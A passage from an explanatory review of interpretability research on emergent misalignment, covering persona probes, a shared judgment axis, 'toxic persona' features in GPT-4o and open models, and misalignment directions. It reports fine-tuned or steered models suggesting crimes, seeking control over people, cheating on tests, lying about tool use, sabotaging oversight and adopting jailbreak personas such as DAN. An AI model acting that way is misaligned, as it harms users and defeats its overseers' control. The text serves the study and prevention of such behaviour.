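By contrast, one experiment found almost no transfer between contexts. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist with 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic answers and half the kind of bad medical and financial advice that produces emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task 78% of the time and lost at most about one point on tests of knowledge and maths. A probe trained on the original assistant scored −0.10 when predicting the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist scored +0.05 when predicting the assistant's. Within their own contexts, the assistant probe scored 0.94 and the sadist probe 0.71.

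This experiment is the closest of these tests to emergent misalignment, and it suggests that fine-tuning can install preferences at least partly separate from the assistant's. But the raw correlations may exaggerate the failure to transfer. The sadist reversed the assistant's ranking of many topics, and the appendix on this experiment doesn't give the overall correlation between the two sets of utilities. If that correlation were −0.5, a score of −0.10 would beat the baseline by more than the evil persona's score did. The experiment also used a fine-tuned persona in Qwen, whereas the successful transfer was between prompted personas in Gemma, so the difference could come from the fine-tuning or the model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have room to keep its personas' preferences more separate. Testing a prompted sadist in Qwen would help to show which was responsible.

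The preference vector also failed to steer Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing at the usual strength was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately than Gemma's. Much stronger steering raised the swing to 0.17 at most. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text uses only part of the network, and this may weaken edits at a single layer. The causal evidence for a shared preference representation therefore comes only from Gemma.

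Even on Gemma, the sharing is incomplete. Across 30 combinations of two non-assistant personas, probes were trained on one persona's activations and tested on the other's. Their predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities of the training persona (0.674) than with those of the test persona (0.43).

Probes from different personas showed no sign of leaning toward the same hidden preferences, such as the assistant's, as one might expect if all personas were masks worn by a single underlying agent. After controlling for the utilities of both personas in each combination, the team found that the remaining predictions most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The assistant's came second, roughly level with Aura's and the strategist's. The personas do seem to share a common component, though. When the team trained a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number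 of tasks, average transfer rose from 0.49 to 0.71. The variety probably helped the probe separate what the personas share from what is specific to each.

The directions themselves look different, with an average cosine of 0.09 between the seven personas' probes and a maximum of 0.31. Random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional residual stream would have a typical cosine of about 0.014, so the probes overlap somewhat, but most researchers who saw only these cosines would conclude that the representations were separate. But Gilg and colleagues argue that many different weight vectors can read the same feature. The covariance-weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used on truth probes would be a good way to check whether these probes do.

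A single persona also has more than one preference direction. The team trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. On tasks from the same mix of topics, the later probes did nearly as well as the first. On unseen topics, probes did much worse after the first removal, so the team concluded that the later ones relied on cues specific to particular topics. However, the second direction tracked the preferences of about 20 prompted personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third did reasonably well on personas with positive values but poorly on those that inverted the model's usual preferences. Preferences that change with the persona therefore seem to occupy at least two dimensions.

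The model also doesn't need the first direction to make its choices. Removing it left 98% to 99% of them unchanged, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions changed more choices, between 4% and 25%, which is odd because a random direction should account for only about 1/5,376 of an activation's squared length on average. That makes the control hard to interpret, but the main result suggests that the model can compute the same preferences in other ways.

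### An axis for good and true

Besides personas, context can mean the kind of judgment a model has to make, such as whether a policy is desirable, a headline is cheerful or a sum is correct. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang looked for a representation shared by all these judgments. They drew on a theory from neuroscience that the brain converts different rewards into a common currency so that it can compare them.

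In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values, such as the claim that abortion should be legal. In one format the model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it, and in another it gave a rating from 0 to 9. The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the activations just before the answer. Without labels, this method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the next direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They defined the axis using 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

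At layer 28, the first principal component explained 26.3% of the variance. A statement's position along it correlated with the model's choice at 0.892, while no other component's correlation reached 0.3. The axes from the two answer formats correlated at 0.761. These results are somewhat expected, because principal component analysis picks out whatever varies most, and just before a one-word answer, in a set balanced between two answers, that is likely to be the coming answer.

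The stronger claim is that the same axis appears in other kinds of judgment. Lu and colleagues derived a valence axis from the model's activations as it classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. They derived a truth axis from statements about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". They then projected each task's activations onto both its own axis and the axis from the value statements. The two sets of projections correlated at 0.964 for valence and 0.995 for truth. The same comparison for simple sums gave 0.988.

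The axes themselves were much less alike, with vector correlations of 0.556 between value and valence and 0.640 between value and truth. Both sets of figures can be correct because the correlation between projections equals the covariance-weighted cosine, which can be much higher than the ordinary cosine when the activations vary mostly along a component that both directions share. The results therefore show that the verdict in a truth task can be read from the value axis, but not that the model represents goodness and truth along one direction.

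Steering gives some evidence that the overlap affects behaviour. Pushing activations along the value axis changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It also changed which word the model picked from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana". When a task required an explanation, steering changed the reasoning as well as the answer.

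### Agreement or value?

An axis could pass all of these tests without representing value. Its positive end corresponds to supporting a statement in the value task, answering "right" in the truth task, and answering "positive" in the valence task. An axis that represents giving an affirmative answer, or agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes, would fit all three.

Lu and colleagues partly ruled out the simplest version of this objection, that the axis only promotes a particular answer token. They used different answer letters in the headline task and found similar effects with numerical ratings. But A always meant support in the value task, and M always meant positive in the headline task. They don't report a version in which the affirmative answer stood for the unfavourable judgment.

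Jiang and colleagues ran that kind of control on the confidence axis they found in Qwen3-8B. They asked the model whether its answer to a maths problem was correct, and separately whether it was incorrect. Steering toward the high end of the axis made the model answer yes more often to the first question and less often to the second. Their axis therefore tracks a judgment about the maths answer, whether yes or no expresses it. Lu and colleagues studied a different axis in a different model, so this result doesn't settle the question for them, but they could use the same control to do so.

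Their supplement helps separate agreement from truth by comparing how well positions along the value axis predict the model's own answers and the correct answers in the alphabet task. The table below uses data from Lu and colleagues. Its two prediction columns give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

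| Model | Correlation of projections | Correlation of axes | AUC for the model's answers | AUC for the truth | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
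| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicts the model's answer better than it predicts the truth. The clearest example is Gemma 2 9B, which barely beat chance at judging alphabetical order. The axis still perfectly separated the statements it called "right" from those it called "wrong", so the "truth axis" in that model mostly tracks its verdict. The largest model is an exception. Its axis separates true from false statements almost perfectly even though 22% of its answers were wrong, so the axis can't be tracking only the coming answer.

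Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give another reason to suspect that the axis is tied to verdicts. They trained some truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B as it read statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," and others when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the probes from the two conditions were almost perpendicular, while probes from differently worded requests for a verdict were closely aligned. Asking for a verdict also improved transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic worked poorly on facts when the prompts didn't ask for a verdict, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 when they did.

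Lu and colleagues derived all three axes from prompts that asked for a verdict, so some of the alignment between the axes may come from the request itself. The preference probe of Gilg and colleagues is a useful comparison because it wasn't trained on verdicts. It still separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen, including when the prompt only asked the model to say the statement. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the order reversed. However, the text-encoder baseline separated true from false about as well and also reversed under an instruction to lie, so much of this result may come from the content of the text.

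Sentence polarity (whether a sentence contains a "not") is a separate confound. Poulis and colleagues found that early-layer probes trained on statements without negation classified negated ones almost exactly backwards. At layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, a direction that reverses under negation explained about as much of the truth-related variance as one that doesn't, and the second direction dominated in later layers. Lu and colleagues took their axis for the same model from layer 13. Their statements about letters and sums couldn't have revealed this problem because they contained no negations.

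Lu and colleagues call their discovery the valence-assent axis, so they accept that agreement is part of it. It is less certain that the axis also contains valence. The best evidence is the choice between two words, where there is no claim to agree with, but words in a pair such as "correct" and "incorrect" are themselves used to agree and disagree. Pairs such as "sunshine" and "plague" would be a better test of valence. So would true but unwelcome statements, such as a report that an earthquake killed thousands, because a model should agree with them without favouring what they describe.

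### A shared scale can carry opposed values

A model can use one scale in every context and still give the same option opposite scores in different contexts, as in the earlier example of patients and programmers. Probe transfer mainly tests whether the scale is shared, while the correlation between two personas' utilities tests whether the scores agree. For Gemma's assistant and evil personas, the results suggest that the scale is partly shared and the scores largely differ.

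A model can represent approval on the same scale in two contexts and still score the same things differently in each. A shared scale is therefore weak evidence that the model has one set of values. To show that its values had merged, a researcher would need to find that the scores had become more alike across contexts, or that training the scores in one context now changed those in another.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on grade-school maths problems and, separately, on multiple-choice science questions. In each case, correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark moved up the confidence axis, but answers to a separate set of harder maths problems did not. The axis tracks confidence rather than desirability, so this isn't a direct test of values. But it shows that a model can use the same scale across contexts even when training changes which answers score highly in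 only one of them.

Different kinds of goodness can also interfere with one another without being the same. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 sentences about good or bad deeds and rewrote each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the grammar were almost uncorrelated with their ratings of the deeds (0.05). But the deeds affected Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

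Qwen's grammar ratings correlated at 0.45 with people's moral ratings, but its moral ratings hardly depended on grammar. Its estimates of an object's worth correlated much more strongly with the morality of the surrounding sentence, at 0.73, than with the object's actual price. In Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues found the strongest sharing between personas, morality clearly influenced grammar ratings (0.40) but had little influence on estimates of worth (0.14). Several closed models showed no effect of morality on grammar ratings, though some of them showed one on estimates of worth.

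Cho and colleagues found that reversing Qwen's activations along the moral direction made its moral ratings less accurate but improved its ratings of grammar and price. The correlation between its estimates of worth and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This fits separate value representations that interfere with each other, since all three kinds of rating should have got worse if they shared one representation. The team reversed the activations because removing the direction had no reliable effect. However, reversal might be expected to reverse the moral bias rather than reduce it, so it isn't clear why the other ratings improved.

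Cho and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that emergent misalignment has the same source. They think different kinds of goodness already lie close together in the model, so training on one kind of bad behaviour shifts or flips a direction that the other kinds partly share. If they are right, bad behaviour could spread from code to medical advice through overlap that existed before fine-tuning, without any new merging of values.

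## Features that change when a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad data

Cho and colleagues suspect that bad behaviour spreads through overlap that exists before fine-tuning. If so, features already in the model should grow stronger after fine-tuning. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first released in June 2025.

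The researchers first widened the range of bad data. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on the correct answers caused no misalignment. Their misalignment score is the share of answers to 44 general prompts in which a grading model found malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

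### From 2.1 million features to ten

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They used pretraining text because they expected the representations behind broad generalisation to form during pretraining. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. The team applied it unchanged to GPT-4o before and after each fine-tuning, so a given feature is the same direction in every model.

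The researchers calculated the change in each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts by subtracting the average before fine-tuning from the average after. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. Each feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

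A rise in a feature's activation shows only that the feature accompanies misalignment, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates. They first used a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and kept the 40 features that produced misaligned answers most often. For each of these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They then selected the ten features with the largest effect. Subtracting these from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misalignment.

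### The toxic persona

Feature #10, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In users' chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules. It responds most strongly to jailbreaks that give the assistant a new character to play, and its peak activation distinguishes these from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. When steered along this feature, GPT-4o answered like a cartoon villain. When a user offered it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over the lives of all people.

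In the main experiments, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and its activation on a single prompt was usually enough to tell them apart. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ranking was based on nine of those misaligned models. There were also exceptions elsewhere. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on human-written answers sometimes gave misaligned replies with little rise in the feature, though these replies tended to occur alongside many incoherent ones, and the team suspects a different cause. The feature also rose in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which had a misalignment score of 0% on the 44 prompts.

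The best evidence about why the feature rises comes from steering the original GPT-4o along #10, without any fine-tuning. This improved its predictions of the wrong answers in all the bad-advice datasets and worsened its predictions of almost all the correct ones. Amplifying the feature therefore immediately helps the model predict bad advice on any subject, and gradient descent strengthens whatever improves prediction. This is a concrete mechanism inside the network for Evans's explanation that each bad example makes the assistant a little more malicious.

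The toxic persona feature also becomes more active before behaviour changes. When the team mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The 44 prompts may be too few to catch rare misbehaviour at lower proportions of bad data, or other features may suppress the toxic persona feature's effect until it is strong enough.

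Some evidence supports the second possibility. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature that fell most activates on explanatory, instructional prose and, in chats, on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour could be suppressed in the original model with little harm. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, causes misalignment when amplified in the original model and reduces it when suppressed in a misaligned one. This suggests that the two kinds of feature play different roles, and that bad-advice training strengthens a cause of misalignment and weakens a protection against it.

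Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law and cars. Broad misalignment appeared in many of these runs, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. The team infers that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Before this training, o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT while reasoning. Afterward, it sometimes named a different character, such as "AntiGPT", a "bad boy persona" or "DAN" (Do Anything Now, a character from a well-known jailbreak). These names are closely analogous to feature #10, but the connection is only an analogy because the dictionary comes from GPT-4o.

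### Quick realignment and a dispute about it

The effect also seemed easy to undo. Fine-tuning the insecure-code GPT-4o again on secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0.1% after 35 training steps, or about 120 examples. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5%. It would be surprising if so few examples could separate merged values, but they could plausibly weaken an amplified feature.

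However, realignment on health advice brought the toxic persona feature only part of the way back to its original level, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one realigned on secure code. The 44 prompts alone would not have revealed this difference. The team suggests that good data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad effect, while good data from the same subject comes closer to reversing the training.

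*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes the speed of realignment. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained this. With lengths equalised and content preserved, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. The GPT-4o comparison is open to the same objection, because health advice differs from code in length and format as well as in quality, though the paper doesn't show that length explains that result. The figure of 120 examples is therefore not a reliable measure of how shallow the change was.

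### Several features, several kinds of misbehaviour

The same study contains good evidence that no single feature controls evil behavior, although the name "toxic persona" suggests that one does. Of the other nine features, six relate to sarcasm or mockery, including sarcastic advice, sarcasm in fiction, understatement and scathing reviews, and three relate to fiction and first-person narrative. The ten directions have higher cosine similarities with one another than random features do, but they are far from identical. The four most similar directions all concern sarcasm.

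The ten features also have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with the satire feature did reduce its accuracy. Different datasets raised different combinations of the features. Obviously wrong advice raised the features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice raised the feature for understatement, and models trained on it were less likely to recommend illegal acts. The insecure-code model was the most unusual, since it gave fewer wrong answers than the others and was more likely to talk about control or violating privacy. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from steering with any one feature.

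Training GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests made it more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The same search found a feature for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. The deception feature was the second most effective at making the original model claim to have used tools it didn't have, and the crimes feature was the most effective at making it sabotage oversight.

The dictionary is so large that feature splitting could account for some of this variety, but splitting alone would not explain why the resulting features cause different misbehaviour and respond to different training data. Behavioural tests outside OpenAI also find differences that a single score does not capture. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall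 rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways.

Some of the unevenness seems to come from the original model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning help predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. It also finds moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that fine-tuning causes on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Both findings are consistent with a partly general shift whose effects vary by question.

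### The same analysis on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, so replications have used open models. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found similar features, including ones for villains, manipulation and sarcasm, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after training on bad medical advice. Removing ten of them at one layer significantly reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it. To the researchers' surprise, these features also became considerably more active in Llama after training on good advice. An increase relative to the original model can therefore be partly due to fine-tuning in general.

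Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, avoided this problem by comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained on harmful answers and one on good answers from the same subject. Changes that come from the subject alone should then cancel out. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on medical, legal and security data. The harmful data produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%, while the good data produced almost no misalignment.

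Between 7% and 27% of features, depending on the model and layer, shifted at all under either kind of training, but this range doesn't measure how many features are involved in misalignment. A small fraction accounted for most of the total change, and even among the 200 largest rises and falls, most features concerned things like formatting, particular words or the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play went up in all four models, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity went down.

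The team picked about 30 promising features per model and steered with each. A fifth of them caused misalignment in models trained on good data. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 for jailbreaks that request an evil or uncensored assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning itself. Features picked at random from the same set, those with large rises, almost never caused misalignment. As in GPT-4o, the effective features produced different kinds of misalignment. In Gemma 2, one led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid moralising about gender, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation.

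Steering away from a feature did not always reduce misalignment by much. In Qwen, subtracting a feature for the view that the end justifies the means cut misalignment from 25% to 4% in the model fine-tuned on bad medical data, but only from 21% to 18% in the one fine-tuned on bad legal data. The medical model evidently depended more on this feature, though the two had similar misalignment rates before steering.

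Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. They found villains from fiction, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political commentary. Fine-tuning a model on the documents most associated with a feature usually raised that feature, and in 8 of 23 cases the feature was among the 200 that rose most. But no model reliably became misaligned while staying coherent after training on human-written documents. They also had GPT-4o mini write questions and assistant-style answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced up to 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3, compared with 4% when the starting documents were random.

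One proposed interpretation is that fine-tuning ties a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. On this view, text about villains can strengthen a villain feature without changing how the assistant behaves. The persona becomes tied to the assistant when the training examples show the assistant giving the bad answer. But the question-and-answer format, or some other property of text written by a language model, could instead cause the change in behavior.

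### Amplification is not fusion

These results are consistent with training amplifying a direction that already existed. The toxic persona feature comes from a dictionary trained on the base model, and steering with it makes the original GPT-4o misaligned. Nadaf also found persona structure before bad-advice training began. None of these studies looked for two separate values that later became one, so they don't rule out fusion, but their results can be explained without it.

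The training does seem to make one feature less context-bound, since a feature that was mostly active on villains' speech becomes active while the assistant gives advice. If Vetter and colleagues' interpretation is right, the villain and the helpful assistant remain separate rather than merging, and the training changes which of them influences the assistant's answers. Restoring the assistant feature in the misaligned GPT-4o models presumably worked so well because the original persona was still there.

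An experiment that intervenes in the training gives more direct evidence of separateness. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that control misalignment, using only a model trained on bad financial advice. They then trained new copies of the original model on bad advice or vulnerable code, penalizing any of these features that moved past its original level in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is the square of max(0, z − z₀), where z is its activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original, so decreases are not penalized.

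The penalty cut broad misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, but it cut the models' tendency to give the bad answers they had been trained on by only about 4%. Features found with financial data therefore also control the broad effect of training on other subjects, which is good evidence that this part of the mechanism is general. The tendency to give the trained bad answers barely depends on these features. If learning to give bad legal advice had fused with a general disposition to do harm, blocking that disposition should have seriously weakened the tendency to give bad legal advice.

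More than one set of features can produce the broad misalignment. When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found other features at the same layer that could now steer the model toward misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the misalignment rate lower.

A fixed dictionary also limits what such comparisons can reveal. Every change appears as a rise or fall in existing features, so a new direction would show up only through the old features it resembles. Crosscoders can in principle do better, but they learn by reconstructing the activations of both models, and a small change on a few inputs adds little to the reconstruction error. As a result, their dictionaries mostly contain features that the two models share.

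In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by reserving most of the dictionary for differences between models and adding a penalty for failing to predict them. In Llama and Qwen models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, they found one feature that controlled misalignment and a separate one that controlled refusal. Steering with the misalignment feature also made the original models misaligned. The feature kept some traces of the training subject. Steering with it produced dismissiveness about safety in the extreme-sports models and speculative schemes in the finance models. In the medical models, though, it often produced financial or generally harmful suggestions instead of medical ones. As a control, the team compared two identical copies of Llama and found no features that stood out as belonging to one copy.

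Even with a better crosscoder, a feature that appears only after fine-tuning may not be new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old feature, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. This is a serious problem for detecting fusion, because two old directions that rotated until they coincided could look like a single new feature.

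### What ranking by average change leaves out

How researchers choose features also affects how general the results look. Ten of OpenAI's 44 prompts are about health. A feature that rises by 1 on every prompt has an average rise of 1. A feature that rises by 4 on the health prompts and nowhere else has an average rise of 40/44, or about 0.91, so it ranks lower even though it rises four times as much on those prompts. None of the prompt categories is about coding, so a feature that mattered only when the model wrote code would show almost no average rise.

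Later steps can add to this bias. The steering step tests each candidate on the same general prompts, which favours features that cause misbehaviour on many of them. Averaging over tokens favours features that stay active through long passages, as many of the final ten do. Averaging over nine models could also add to the bias, although Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features.

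They also repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features stayed in the top 100, so their high ranks don't depend on the choice of general prompts. Two of the other features, for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative, dropped out of the top 1,000. A search starting from this second list would have missed those two and may have found others instead.

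A general ranking could miss some features in the open models. Vetter and colleagues prioritized features that ranked high in several subjects, but some features that caused misalignment had ranked high in only one or two. The table shows some of their results.

| Feature and model | Rank after legal training | Rank after medical training | Rank after security training | Misaligned answers when steered |
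|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil or uncensored persona, Gemma 3 | 87 | 120 | 92 | 62% |
| Sarcastic praise, Gemma 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10% |
| End justifies the means, Qwen2.5 | 107 | 645 | 1,430 | 16% |
| Support for lethal force, Gemma 3 | 200 | 4,063 | Fell | 13% |
| Taboo subjects, Gemma 3 | 31 | 6,834 | 56 | 9% |

Across all four models, a feature's rank did not correlate with how strongly it steered behaviour. The most effective feature found in Qwen was the one for the end justifying the means, but only training on the legal data put it in the top 200. Sarcastic praise rose more consistently than any other feature in the table but had a modest effect on behaviour. A large average change can also just reflect the subject of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that an AI agent can use these averages to work out what a model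 was fine-tuned to do.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who also worked on the GPT-4o study, later proposed a different way to choose candidate features. Their *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is −(g·d)((a − ā)·d), where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the prediction error for that answer. The first factor measures how much moving along d would make the answer more likely, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. A feature scores near zero if it is irrelevant to the answer, however active it is, or if it is at its usual level.

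The researchers applied this method to 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from a model trained on bad health information. The 100 features with the largest difference in attribution included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 with the largest change in activation. The researchers also studied a different model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both cases, and it was also the most effective at steering toward either behaviour. It is most active on heated political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative".

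Dupre la Tour and Mossing found such a broad feature by another method, which suggests that the generality does not result just from ranking features by average change. But they also averaged their scores over prompts, so a feature that causes misbehaviour on only one kind of question would still tend to rank low.

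## Comparing directions between separately fine-tuned models

If training on bad advice mainly strengthens a general feature the model already has, models fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and insecure code should all change along roughly the same direction. If the model instead represents bad behaviour separately for each subject, the directions should differ. Researchers test this by computing a misalignment direction in each fine-tuned model and comparing these directions.

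Merging happens between contexts within one model, so comparing separately fine-tuned models doesn't test it directly. If two models have the same direction, fine-tuning may have strengthened a general representation that each already had. Matching directions are therefore at least as consistent with this strengthening as with merging.

### How to compute a misalignment direction

The usual method is the subtraction of averages described earlier for honesty, here a model's average activation on misaligned answers minus its average on aligned ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use N prompts, each with one answer of each kind. At a given layer, they average the residual stream over all the tokens of an answer, so that long answers don't count for more than short ones. If mᵢ is the resulting vector for the misaligned answer to prompt i and aᵢ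 is the vector for the aligned answer, the direction is

v = (1/N) Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ).

Researchers then scale the direction v to length 1. Repeating this at every layer of two models gives a cosine between their directions for each layer, and most studies report the average or the range. The cosine is meaningful only if both models use the same coordinates, so researchers usually fine-tune copies of one original model.

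The choice of answers can make the models' directions look more alike or less alike than they really are. Haseeb and Tahir had all their models read the same 50 pairs of answers, which one of those models had written. Copies of one model will produce similar activations when they read the same text, so their directions may look alike even if the models misbehave for different reasons. Other studies use each model's own answers. One model's misaligned answers may then be short and reckless while another's contain code, and the directions will reflect this difference in style.

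Sampling error also keeps cosines below 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed vectors for 36 datasets, using random subsets drawn from 500 examples per dataset. For most datasets, the vector from 100 examples had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500. The true agreement is probably a little lower, because the 500 examples include the 100. A cosine of 0.8 between vectors from two separately trained models would therefore be high.

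### The case for convergence

Anna Soligo and colleagues made the main claim of convergence in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Nadaf, the directions from models trained on different bad datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other in all but four layers. All the models were low-rank fine-tunes of one released model. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small update, called an adapter, that is added to them.

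The direction also transferred between models. Removing it at every layer of one model reduced the misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it from models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Soligo and colleagues noted that one effective direction does not rule out a representation with several dimensions.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports somewhat lower cosines in six LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 32B. The directions for harmful answers had cosines between 0.65 and 0.81 among the models trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The cosine was 0.81 between the models trained on legal and security advice, and 0.70 to 0.72 between either of those and the medical model.

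Probes for harmful answers also worked better than chance in all 30 combinations of training and test model, including those with a model trained on insecure code. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because every copy of a model may represent harmful text in much the same way, whatever caused that copy to produce it.

The same experiments show that models can share a direction for harmful behaviour without sharing the rest of a persona. The researchers asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned one in 96% to 100% of runs. The legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned one. Yet across ten answers to each question, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of questions and the security model to 97%.

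Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing itself as misaligned. The cosine similarity between different models' self-description directions ranged from 0.13 to 0.89. The medical and legal models had similar directions for harmful answers but described themselves in opposite ways. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning on any kind of bad advice turns the assistant into the same malicious character.

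### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads by similarity to the training data and that no single direction explains it in all models. They tested twelve model-dataset combinations, using six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The datasets contained insecure code or bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Unlike Soligo and colleagues, they updated all of each model's weights.

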